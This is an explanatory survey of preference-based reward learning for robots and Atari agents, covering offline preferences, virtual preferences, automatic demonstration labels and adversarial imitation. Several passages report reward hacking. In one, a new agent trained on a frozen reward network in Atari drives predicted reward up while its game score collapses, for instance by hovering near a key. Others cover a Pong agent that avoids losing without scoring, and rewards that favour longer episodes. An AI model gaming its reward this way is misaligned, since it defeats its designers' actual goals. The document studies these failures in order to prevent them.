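# Virtual preferences: comparing a learning agent with offline demonstrations to train its reward function

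## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why comparisons on old data can fail

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, often a simulated robot, on a task for which nobody has written down a score. A person watches pairs of short recordings of behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network learns a score from those choices, and the agent then learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. The approach suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify or demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg as an example of a goal that is hard to express as a formula over a robot's sensors. In the paper's experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

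Some methods add comparisons that no person made. A rule labels recorded behaviour as better than whatever the agent is doing now, and the network trains on these labels alongside the human ones. Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024) named these virtual preferences in *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*. They are meant to address a weakness in the comparisons people make on old data, even though they seem to add no knowledge of the task.

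### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment take turns. The *state* is the information available to the agent at a given moment. For a robot arm, this is roughly its joint angles, their velocities and the position of the object in front of it. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as applying a torque to each joint. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and running it produces a sequence of states and actions called a *trajectory*. A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. Most algorithms discount the sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes expected return. A designer usually supplies r, but in preference-based learning r is unknown and has to be inferred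 from the comparisons.

One more quantity matters a good deal later. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γ^(t−1) · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t = 1, 2, 3, …

The values of ρ(s, a) sum to 1/(1 − γ) over all state-action pairs, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A policy's expected discounted return is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs. An error in r therefore affects the return only at pairs where ρ is above zero, and ρ changes whenever the policy does.

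Most of the experiments in later sections use *soft actor-critic*, a learning algorithm for continuous actions such as torques. It trains two kinds of network together: a critic, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state, and an actor, which is the policy itself and is trained to favour actions with high estimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the agent trying varied actions. The algorithm can also learn from the experience of older versions of the policy, because it stores each step in a *replay buffer* (with room for a million steps in Zhang and colleagues' set-up) and draws random batches from it for each update. The buffer therefore mixes the agent's clumsy early behaviour with its recent behaviour, and samples of the agent's behaviour usually come from this mixture.

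### From choices to numbers

Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds. Let R₁ be the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Chess players know a close relative: a gap in Elo points predicts the chance that one player beats the other, and here a gap in summed reward predicts the chance that one clip wins. Training adjusts the reward network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

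loss = −[μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)].

The label μ is (1, 0) if the person chose clip 1, (0, 1) if they chose clip 2, and (½, ½) if they called it a tie. If the person could not compare the two clips, Christiano and colleagues dropped the pair.

Suppose the network currently gives the three steps of clip 1 the rewards 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and the three steps of clip 2 the rewards 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the annotator picks clip 1 is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the annotator does pick clip 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If training then widens the difference to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the annotator picks clip 2 instead, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the update pushes the two sums together much harder than it would have pushed them apart had the annotator picked clip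 1. The label doesn't indicate which of the three steps made the preferred clip better. The network has to infer that from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

People also make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps it at 0.95, however much the clips differ in reward.

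Adding 10 to the reward of every step changes the sums to 31.5 and 30.5. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss do not change. Comparisons of equal-length clips therefore determine differences in reward but do not determine its overall level. If the clips had three and five steps, the constant would not cancel. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant spread. Ren and Xie (2026) note in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that shifting all returns equally does not change which policy is best. That holds in their setting, where every trajectory has the same length, but the constant matters again once comparisons extend beyond the recordings.

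### Asking during training, or before it

The 2017 method collects comparisons *online*. The agent acts, the system picks pairs of clips from its latest trajectories, people compare them, the reward network updates, and the agent trains on the updated reward while the system collects the next clips. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. But someone has to be there while the agent trains. A run on an Atari game took about a day and needed roughly five hours of labelling, and Zhang and colleagues complain that annotators spend most of their time waiting for trajectories.

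Christiano and colleagues tested a variant of their method that collected all the comparisons at the start, an obvious way to save effort, and it did badly. As the agent improved, its occupancy measure moved away from the behaviour in the early clips, and the reward network had captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the video table-tennis game, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training.

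Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, instead proposed *offline preferences*, which compare clips from existing recordings. An annotator compares pairs of clips, and a reward network is trained to fit the answers. The network then scores every step in the recordings. An offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from a fixed dataset without acting, then learns a policy from the scored recordings.

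*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) gives a fuller account and makes a good case for the idea. No robot has to make a risky or useless movement just so that somebody can judge it. A few comparisons can be enough, particularly if the system asks about clips on which several copies of the reward network disagree. With a million recorded steps from a small simulated maze, 15 comparisons produced a policy that did nearly as well as one trained with the true reward, though 15 were too few in a larger maze. The recordings also need not contain the desired behaviour. From 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole hinged to it, the method learned to keep the pole up and in view for an average of 111 steps out of 200, against 23 in the data. In a pilot study, all six participants taught an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise,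 although the recordings showed journeys between random points.

Shin and colleagues found that the reward hardly matters on many standard offline benchmarks. With medium-quality recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, a policy trained with a constant reward on every step scored 1,193, while one trained with the true reward scored 1,152. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so decent recordings produce a decent policy almost regardless of the reward. Because a high score on such a task is not evidence of a good learned reward, Shin and colleagues moved their main tests to tasks where a trivial reward does hurt performance.

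In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on simulated manipulation tasks, using ten comparisons per task. On a sweeping task, their learned reward scored 78.5 and a reward of zero everywhere scored 29.0. On a pushing task, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 59.1 and 57.5.

### What the recordings have to cover

In recent theory, the central requirement for offline data is *coverage*: the recordings must include, often enough, the situations that a good policy would get into. Ren and Xie measure coverage with a coefficient C. For each state-action pair at each step of the task, they divide how often the best policy visits the pair by how often the behaviour policy (the policy that produced the recordings) visits it. C is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy is in some situation at step 30 in half of its runs, and the behaviour policy is in it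 at that step in one run out of a hundred, then C is at least 50.

For offline preferences between whole trajectories, Ren and Xie prove that the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount that grows, in its leading term, like

H² · √(C / n),

where H is the number of steps in a trajectory and n the number of compared pairs. The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the networks can represent the true reward and values well enough. Since C and n enter only as a ratio, raising C from 2 to 50 means collecting 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

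If the best policy relies on something absent from the recordings, C is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that no algorithm can then guarantee an improvement over the behaviour policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the proper qualification that improvement is impossible "without further assumptions".

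Can more questions make up for thin recordings? Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests that they cannot. Their bound on the shortfall is a sum of two terms. One depends on coverage and shrinks as the number of recorded trajectories grows, and the other shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. An annotator who answers another thousand questions reduces only the second. The same split fits their finding that about ten comparisons often give reasonable performance when the dataset is large, because the recordings already carry the information about how the world responds to actions. (The theorem concerns an idealised version of the algorithm, so it makes the finding plausible and does not quite explain it.)

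Being able to design the recordings helps. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that there is a sampling policy that can be computed before training and guarantees near-optimal coverage in all later rounds. In robotics, the recordings usually come from elsewhere and were made for another purpose, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody controls their distribution.

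Ren and Xie, like Yang and colleagues, need the recordings to cover only the best policy because their algorithms are pessimistic. These algorithms assume the worst where the data are thin, and so avoid those areas. An agent that explores and trusts the learned reward everywhere has no such protection. Even if the recordings cover the best policy perfectly, the learned reward could be badly wrong in the situations the agent encounters early in training.

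### Pusher, and the states outside the recordings

Zhang and colleagues study that combination. People make all their judgements before training, but the agent then gathers new experience by acting in the environment. They point to the problem of *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the behaviour a reward function was trained on and the behaviour it must score.

Their example is Pusher, a simulated task in which a robot arm must push a white cylinder to a red spot. In the recordings, the arm is at the cylinder, pushing it. Its states form clusters, probably because only a limited number of joint configurations are feasible there. A new agent hasn't learned to push the cylinder, so its early states are scattered almost evenly over the state space, often with the arm far from the cylinder, and barely overlap with the recorded ones.

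Suppose the comparisons have led the network to give 0.7 per step for pushing towards the spot and 0.2 for pushing askew. No comparison covers an arm waving about in an empty corner, so the reward there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. It could be 0.1, which gives the agent a reason to leave the corner. It could also be 0.9, in which case soft actor-critic will train the agent to stay there and wave, with no annotators available to correct the reward. The loss on the offline preferences is identical in both cases, so a low loss doesn't show that the reward is right for behaviour the comparisons don't cover. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a reward trained on offline preferences alone did fail to rank the agent's behaviour on Pusher.

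The Pong failure has the same cause, but there the reward went wrong after the agent had improved, because the comparisons covered only weak early play. On Pusher the comparisons cover the region around the task, so the reward can go wrong before the agent has learned anything. The agent's occupancy measure keeps changing during training in both cases, so even a well-chosen extra batch of comparisons would become outdated too.

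### Comparisons that nobody makes

The reward network lacks training data about the agent's current behaviour, and offline preferences were supposed to make human judgements of that behaviour unnecessary. A virtual preference supplies this data by comparing offline data with the agent's own behaviour, using a rule instead of an annotator to label the comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' basic version, the system draws one state-action pair from the recordings and one from the replay buffer, and labels the recorded pair as better. The comparison then goes into a Bradley–Terry loss like any other. The system can generate new comparisons at every update without human labelling, so the reward network always has some training data from the agent's recent behaviour.

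This differs from labelling by a *simulated annotator*, a program that looks up the task's true reward and marks as preferred whichever clip earned more. Researchers often use one instead of paying people to label every experiment. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human contractors. Zhang and colleagues used one in their main experiments to label all 1,225 possible pairs of 50 recorded clips. Those labels are offline preferences, even though a program wrote them, because they stand in for judgements that a person could have made and carry information about the task.

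The rule behind a virtual preference ranks items only by where they came from, without access to the true reward. For example, it ranks a recorded moment in which the arm misses the cylinder above a clean push by an agent that has been training for some time, even though a simulated annotator would prefer the agent's push.

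## Automatic labels from demonstrations in Atari (2018)

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used a rule of this kind six years before it had a name. They wanted to fix two weaknesses they saw in the method of Christiano and colleagues. Random exploration produces clips with little variety, and an annotator who sees only such clips can't convey much about the task. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. So they added recordings of an expert playing each game. The agent learned directly from these recordings, and in some experiments the recordings also supplied extra comparisons, which Ibarz and colleagues called autolabels.

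In Atari, the agent chooses from 18 discrete actions (joystick positions, with or without the fire button), whereas the robot torques in later work can take any value in a range. The learning algorithm, *deep Q-learning from demonstrations*, relies on discrete actions. Its network estimates the return for each action separately, and the agent nearly always takes the one with the highest estimate. Torques have too many possible values to list this way, so soft actor-critic needs a separate actor. The automatic labels carry over to robots more easily, because the reward network received only screen images, with the score blacked out, and not the agent's action.

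### How the labels enter training

With the full number of labels, the protocol runs as follows.

1. An expert game tester records between three and nine episodes of each game.
2. The policy trains on these demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The main loss pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.
3. This imitating policy plays the game, and the system draws 500 random pairs of clips from its play. Each clip has 25 steps and lasts about 1.7 seconds.
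4. The annotator labels the 500 pairs.
5. If the experiment uses automatic labels, the system takes each of the two clips in each pair, matches it with a random clip from the demonstrations, and labels the demonstration as better. The 500 pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this gives 1,000 automatic labels.
6. The reward network trains on all the labels for 50,000 batches.
7. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches. Part of its loss needs a reward for every demonstrated step, and the reward network can now provide one.
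8. The main loop begins. The agent plays 100,000 steps, the annotator compares clips from that play, and the reward network trains for another 6,250 batches. This repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

The system makes automatic labels only once, before the main loop starts. They make up two-thirds of the reward network's first training set (1,000 out of 1,500). The annotator then adds another 6,300 labels, which reduces the automatic share to about 13% by the end.

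In every automatic pair, the losing clip comes from the initial policy, a crude imitator that has not yet done any reinforcement learning. Because no pair includes the agent's later play, the labels don't become wrong if the agent overtakes the expert, but they also give the reward network no information about that play.

An individual label can still be wrong from the start, for example if the expert loses a life in one clip while the imitator happens to score in the other. The same loss is applied to automatic labels and annotators' labels, with the usual allowance for one random answer in ten.

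### What Ibarz and colleagues compared

Ibarz and colleagues tested nine games, with three runs of each set-up. The full schedule had 6,800 labels from the annotator, 500 in the first batch and the rest at a declining rate during training. Reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels from the annotator, with proportionally fewer automatic labels. They assume a person can label 750 pairs per hour. At that rate, the full schedule takes about nine hours, and labelling another 1,000 pairs by hand would take 80 minutes more.

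A simulated annotator that consulted the game's score did most of the labelling. Human contractors labelled some runs, but those runs had no automatic labels, so the results for automatic labels all come from runs with the simulated annotator. A peer reviewer of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) worried that such an annotator might simply help the agent learn a copy of the game's own reward. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents did clearly worse with contractors than with the simulated annotator. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

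The demonstrations can affect the final score in two ways. They train the policy during pretraining, and they keep training it throughout the run because the replay buffer never discards the expert's steps and the margin loss stays on. They can also train the reward network through the automatic labels. To measure the first effect, Ibarz and colleagues compared agents with and without demonstrations, using no automatic labels. To measure the second, they trained all agents on demonstrations and compared those with and without automatic labels.

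| Game | Expert's average score | Effect of demonstrations on policy training | Effect of automatic labels | Agent's score with automatic labels, full schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | helped | helped | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | helped | helped | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | helped | helped | 3,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | helped | not significant | 14,000 |
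| Beamrider | 16,204 | not significant | not significant | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | not significant | not significant | 19 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | possibly hurt | not significant | 500 |
| Enduro | 641 | hurt | not significant | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | not significant | hurt | 85 |

The two effects often differ. In Q*bert, demonstrations helped the policy so much that training with them and about 1,100 labels beat training with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations, but the automatic labels brought no significant improvement.

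### Why the labels helped in three games

Ibarz and colleagues chose Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge because they are hard to explore. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes Montezuma's Revenge as one of the most difficult Atari games because its rewards are so sparse. A 1.7-second clip of such a game usually contains no points, so the simulated annotator labels a large share of the pairs as ties. Each tie trains the network to give both clips similar total rewards, so a network trained mostly on ties learns a nearly flat reward. If nine in ten of the first 500 pairs were ties, the annotator would contribute 50 labels that favour one clip, compared with 1,000 from the automatic rule.

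The rule can also rank two clips that earn the same score. Suppose the expert walks towards a key in one clip and the imitator jumps on the spot in another, and neither earns any points. The simulated annotator would label the pair a tie, but the rule labels the expert's clip as better. Over many such pairs, the learned reward should become higher for screens along the expert's route than for screens of aimless play, which gives the agent some guidance before it scores any points. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it would account for the pattern across games. In Q*bert the score rises with each tile the agent covers, so ordinary comparisons probably carry enough information.

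Automatic labels had their most striking effect in Private Eye. Without them, training on preferences seriously damaged the agent's performance, leaving it worse than an agent that only imitated the expert. Adding the labels removed this damage. A nearly flat, noisy reward would plausibly lead a pretrained policy away from the expert's route, and 1,000 labels favouring that route would counteract this. The agent scored 52,000 points, more than the 42,500 that the same algorithm reaches when it trains on the game's real score. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because training on preferences also beat training on the real score in Pong, where the labels made no significant difference.

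The labels helped, but the agent still did not solve these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored less than a tenth as much as the expert.

### Why they hurt in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and removes bricks without the player having to return it. The expert never did this. Ibarz and colleagues blame the harm on these weak demonstrations, which averaged 38 points. The automatic labels favour screens of ordinary play, and no demonstration clip shows a ball behind the wall. The reward network gets no evidence about tunnelling until the agent digs a tunnel by chance and the annotator happens to compare a clip of it.

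This explanation is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Breakout scores were especially noisy because a run scores much higher if the agent discovers the tunnel. There were only three runs of each set-up, so one lucky run could shift the average considerably.

Weak demonstrations can't be the whole explanation either. The expert lost at Pong by eight points on average and was poor at Enduro, a driving game, yet the automatic labels did no significant harm in either. This may be because good play in those games looks much like the expert's play with fewer mistakes. The initial policy is a worse version of the expert, so preferring the expert still favours returning more balls or crashing less often. In Breakout, however, the best strategy leads to screens that the expert never produced. If so, poor demonstrations are less of a problem for the learned reward than demonstrations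 that lack the right strategy altogether, though nine games are too few to settle this.

Demonstrations hurt the agent in Enduro through the policy's own training, which is why this effect needs to be separated from their effect on the reward function. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the margin loss, the agent improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Two of the peer reviewers had asked why the expert's steps should stay in the replay buffer permanently if the expert might play badly. The same question applies to the automatic labels, which stay in the reward network's training set until training ends.

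Ibarz and colleagues also tried training the reward on annotated pairs of demonstration clips, hoping to cover more of the game than the agent's own play did. This made no difference to performance. These comparisons resemble the offline preferences that Shin and colleagues later proposed, except that Ibarz and colleagues used them alongside comparisons of the agent's play. Two clips by the same expert may not differ much, and in games with sparse rewards many such pairs would be ties. The automatic labels always contrast the expert with a weaker player, which may be why they had an effect when these comparisons did not. Ibarz and colleagues report the failure in two sentences, without figures, so it is hard to know how general it is.

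### Training a new agent on a finished reward

In the last experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent from scratch on its rewards. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although its task should have been easier because the network was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward it collected from the network rose dramatically during training, while its game score collapsed.

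Part of the problem was the timing of the learned reward, which matched the game's score fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. If the network rewards the character for getting near a key, and not only for picking it up, an agent can collect reward by hovering nearby. During the original training, the annotator would soon see clips of the hovering and mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues did see the score dip temporarily in the original runs while the predicted reward rose, but exploitation persisted only when the feedback had stopped. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also concludes from this result that nothing can close the loopholes the agent finds without further feedback.

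This reward network was trained on labels from an entire successful run, unlike the one in Christiano and colleagues' Pong failure. It still failed, because the new agent learned differently and developed behaviour that the first agent had not shown often enough for anyone to correct. A good score for the agent trained alongside a reward network is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

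In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) applied this test to a continuous control task, HalfCheetah, which simulates a two-legged runner. They used soft actor-critic and a simulated annotator. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. When the original agent trained for longer, it performed better, but new agents trained on its reward performed worse. With eight million steps of training, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, whereas with one million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward network overfits to good running and then gives poor guidance to an untrained agent. They caution that HalfCheetah's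 reward is very simple and that the Atari failures may have another cause.

If McKinney and colleagues are right, a reward network needs to keep some comparisons between weak and strong behaviour in its training data. The automatic labels of 2018 are comparisons of this kind, though McKinney's group did not test them.

Reusing a learned reward sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes training new policies on reward functions corrected with feedback. Longer training improved the result in a simulated pandemic, but in a glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than had been used to learn the reward.

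### Labels that stay fixed

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) uses nearly the same rule as the 2018 work, labelling any demonstration as preferred to any trajectory from a policy that imitates the demonstrations. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead label demonstrations as preferred to the agent's current and future behaviour, so the comparisons change with that behaviour, as in Zhang and colleagues' virtual preferences.

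Once the agent overtakes the expert, renewing the labels loses the safety of the 2018 version. It also makes the method more like generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Ibarz and colleagues had already noted that their automatic labels were closely related to that approach.

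## Demonstrations and preferences in adversarial imitation (2021–2023)

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains an agent from demonstrations alone, without a hand-written reward function or human comparisons of clips. Behavioural cloning is a simpler method, in which a policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that its prediction errors compound over an episode. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next prediction is worse. The adversarial method lets the agent act during training and compares its behaviour with the expert's.

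Training repeats three steps.

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the system stores the state-action pairs it visits.
2. A classifier called the *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's pairs from the agent's. Its output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning on the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is high wherever the discriminator takes the agent's behaviour for the expert's.

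A pair with D = 0.1 earns a reward of 0.11, and a pair with D = 0.9 earns 2.30. As the agent improves, the discriminator's task gets harder. Once the two kinds of behaviour are indistinguishable, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every pair.

Other versions use a different reward formula. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) uses log D − log(1 − D), which is negative when D is below 0.5. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the agent can collect more of it by making episodes last longer, even if it imitates no better. In Hopper, for example, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent collects more reward by staying upright, however it hops. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare such design choices and found that −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on tasks with episodes of varying length. They suspect that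 the bias toward longer episodes, more than imitation, drove much of the learning. The advantage disappeared when they extended episodes that ended early with an artificial "absorbing" state. The constant that cancels when comparing clips of equal length matters here because the agent can change the length of an episode.

### The ranking inside the game

Ho and Ermon did not present their method as a way of learning from rankings. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, point out that it contains one. Let ρ_E be the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_A the agent's, both rescaled in this section so that their values sum to 1. Leaving aside some regularisation, adversarial imitation solves

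min over policies, max over reward functions f, of E_E[f] − E_A[f],

where E_E[f] is the average of f over the expert's visits and E_A[f] is its average over the agent's. The reward player looks for the function under which the expert outscores the agent by the most, and the policy player tries to close the gap. A reward that is the same everywhere gives a gap of zero. The reward with the largest gap must therefore score the expert at least as high as the agent. This holds at every update, for whatever policy the agent has at the time, and no annotator is involved.

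The ranking "expert above agent" is effectively a virtual preference, but it applies to average scores, so a single step by the agent can still score higher than one by the expert. Ibarz and colleagues made such comparisons once, before the main loop, whereas adversarial imitation repeats them whenever the agent changes.

There is a good argument for training this way even though nobody knows the true reward. If the reward player could choose the true reward, the agent's true shortfall can't exceed the largest gap that player finds, so closing the largest gap also closes the true one. But closing the gap doesn't require the agent to do better than the expert. In Breakout, no demonstration shows the ball behind the wall, so the discriminator would learn to label such a screen as the agent's, and the agent would receive little reward for reaching it.

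Demonstrations also leave most behaviour unranked. An arm that almost grasps a door handle and an arm that waves in the air both differ from the expert, and even unlimited expert data would not show which is closer to success. Comparisons between imperfect attempts can show this, but determining a reward function from comparisons alone takes many of them. Sikchi and colleagues wanted a method that could use both demonstrations and comparisons.

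### A loss with fixed targets

In the ranking game, the reward player fits a reward that satisfies a dataset of ranked pairs of behaviours. The policy player maximises that reward with soft actor-critic. If the dataset only ranks the expert above the agent and the reward player maximises the reward gap between them, the game reduces to adversarial imitation. If the dataset contains only rankings of old trajectories and the reward player uses the Bradley–Terry loss, the game reduces to T-REX, a 2019 method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations before the agent starts to act.

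Sikchi and colleagues propose a different loss, which gives each side of a ranking a fixed target. For the expert and the agent, it is

L_k(R) = E_A[R(s, a)²] + E_E[(R(s, a) − k)²].

It pulls the reward towards 0 wherever the agent goes and towards k wherever the expert goes. Where both go, the two targets conflict, and the outcome depends on how often each visits. The part of the loss that involves a single pair (s, a) is

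ρ_A · R² + ρ_E · (R − k)².

Its derivative with respect to R is 2ρ_A · R + 2ρ_E · (R − k). Setting this to zero gives the best reward for that pair:

R* = k · ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A).

With k = 10, a pair that the expert visits three times as often as the agent gets a reward of 7.5. A pair they visit equally often gets 5, one that only the expert visits gets 10, and one that only the agent visits gets 0.

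The formula depends on the two frequencies only through the *density ratio* w = ρ_E / ρ_A, or how common a pair is in the demonstrations relative to the agent's behaviour, and can be written as R* = k · w / (1 + w). Minimising the cross-entropy in the same way shows that the best discriminator is also ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A), so with k = 1 the reward in the ranking game equals the output of an ideal discriminator. The optimisation is different, because the reward stays between 0 and k by construction and the network fits fixed numbers, which is easier than widening a gap that has no natural limit.

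This loss would directly address the problem from Pusher. If the agent waves its arm in an empty corner that no recording contains, the reward there goes to 0, whatever the network had extrapolated before. But the loss uses no information about the task. R* measures how characteristic a step is of the demonstrator, so a mistake that the demonstrator makes and the agent doesn't would get a reward of k.

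### The bound, and how extra rankings can loosen it

Sikchi and colleagues prove that an agent at equilibrium performs almost as well as the expert. Equilibrium here means that the reward fits the current behaviour well and that the agent can hardly improve its return under that reward. Three quantities enter the bound besides k and the discount factor γ. The first, ε_π, is how much learned return the agent still misses. The second, ε_r, measures the error from fitting the reward to finitely many samples. Finally, R_max is the largest learned reward allowed. If the true reward lies between 0 and R_E, then

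|J(expert) − J(agent)| ≤ (4 R_E / (1 − γ)) · √( ((1 − γ) ε_π + 4 R_max √(2 ε_r)) / k ),

where J is the true expected return. (The main text of the paper omits the 2 under the inner root, which the proof includes.)

The proof starts from the agent's policy being near-optimal under the learned reward, which means the expert can't outscore the agent by more than ε_π under that reward. The learned reward is close to R*, so the gap under R* is also small. That gap equals k times a measure of the distance between ρ_E and ρ_A, so dividing by k bounds the distance. Two policies with nearly the same occupancy measure earn nearly the same return under any bounded reward, including the true one.

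The bound is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99, a true reward between 0 and 1, k equal to R_max and a perfectly optimised policy, an ε_r of one in a million still permits a shortfall of about 30 out of a maximum return of 100. The theorem also describes the equilibrium without showing that training reaches it. Its main use is to show which errors matter. In theory, a larger k is better, but in practice intermediate values worked best, and k = 10 was the best of those tested. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the reward, since very large or very small rewards make deep reinforcement learning harder.

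The game can also rank behaviours between the two extremes, such as the near-miss at the door handle, by giving each its own target between 0 and k. These targets can shrink the gap that the loss is meant to create. Suppose k = 10 and the expert and the agent visit a pair equally often, so its best reward is 5. If an intermediate behaviour with a target of 2.5 visits the pair twice as often as either, the best reward falls to (10 + 2 × 2.5) / 4 = 3.75, as it would in the original two-way game with k = 7.5. The bound has k in its denominator, so this smaller effective k loosens it. A target of 9 would instead raise the reward to 7 and the effective k to 14.

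Sikchi and colleagues hypothesise that informative rankings compensate for a smaller gap by making the reward easier to learn from, which lowers ε_π. In their experiments, extra rankings sped up learning without reducing final performance. This is encouraging, but they sorted the intermediate behaviours with the true reward or built them by a formula, and they always placed a good expert at the top.

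### Where the additional rankings come from

The easiest source of intermediate trajectories is interpolation. The system lines up one of the agent's trajectories with one of the expert's, step by step, and averages the numbers that describe each state. If a knee joint is at 0.2 radians in the agent's 40th step and at 0.6 in the expert's, the halfway trajectory has it at 0.4. If targets are evenly spaced, the halfway trajectory's target is also midway between the other two. Sikchi and colleagues used five interpolated trajectories per pair, with targets that rise fastest near the agent's trajectory, so that a poor agent gets a clear signal at the start.

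Nobody performed these intermediate trajectories, and some may be physically impossible. The ranking they imply is correct if the true reward is a linear function of the observations and the expert is better. Otherwise, they are best understood as smoothing the reward between the two kinds of behaviour. Training was faster and steadier with them, but Sikchi and colleagues consider the trajectories' contribution relatively small. They credit most of the improvement over earlier methods to the new loss, the range of the reward and the schedule of updates.

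*Offline rankings*, by contrast, add information about the task. They order old trajectories by performance and so serve as offline preferences. The full loss is a weighted sum of two L_k terms, one for ranking the expert above the agent and one for the offline rankings, with the expert always ranked above the best offline trajectory.

Sikchi and colleagues derive two variants from a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves while anticipating the follower's best response. The variants differ in which of the agent's behaviour they rank below the expert's. In the first, the policy leads. This variant trains the reward almost to convergence on recent behaviour only, then updates the policy for a small number of steps. In the second, the reward leads, and it changes slowly because the training data includes everything the agent has done since the start.

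Sikchi and colleagues compared the two variants by changing the Hopper task after 100,000 steps. When they replaced the demonstrations with ones of hopping backwards, the variant that used recent behaviour adapted faster, because the other had to unlearn its old rankings. When they instead made the robot 20% heavier, the variant that used the full history adapted faster, because its reward described good hopping more generally, while the other's had been fitted only to the agent's behaviour at the time.

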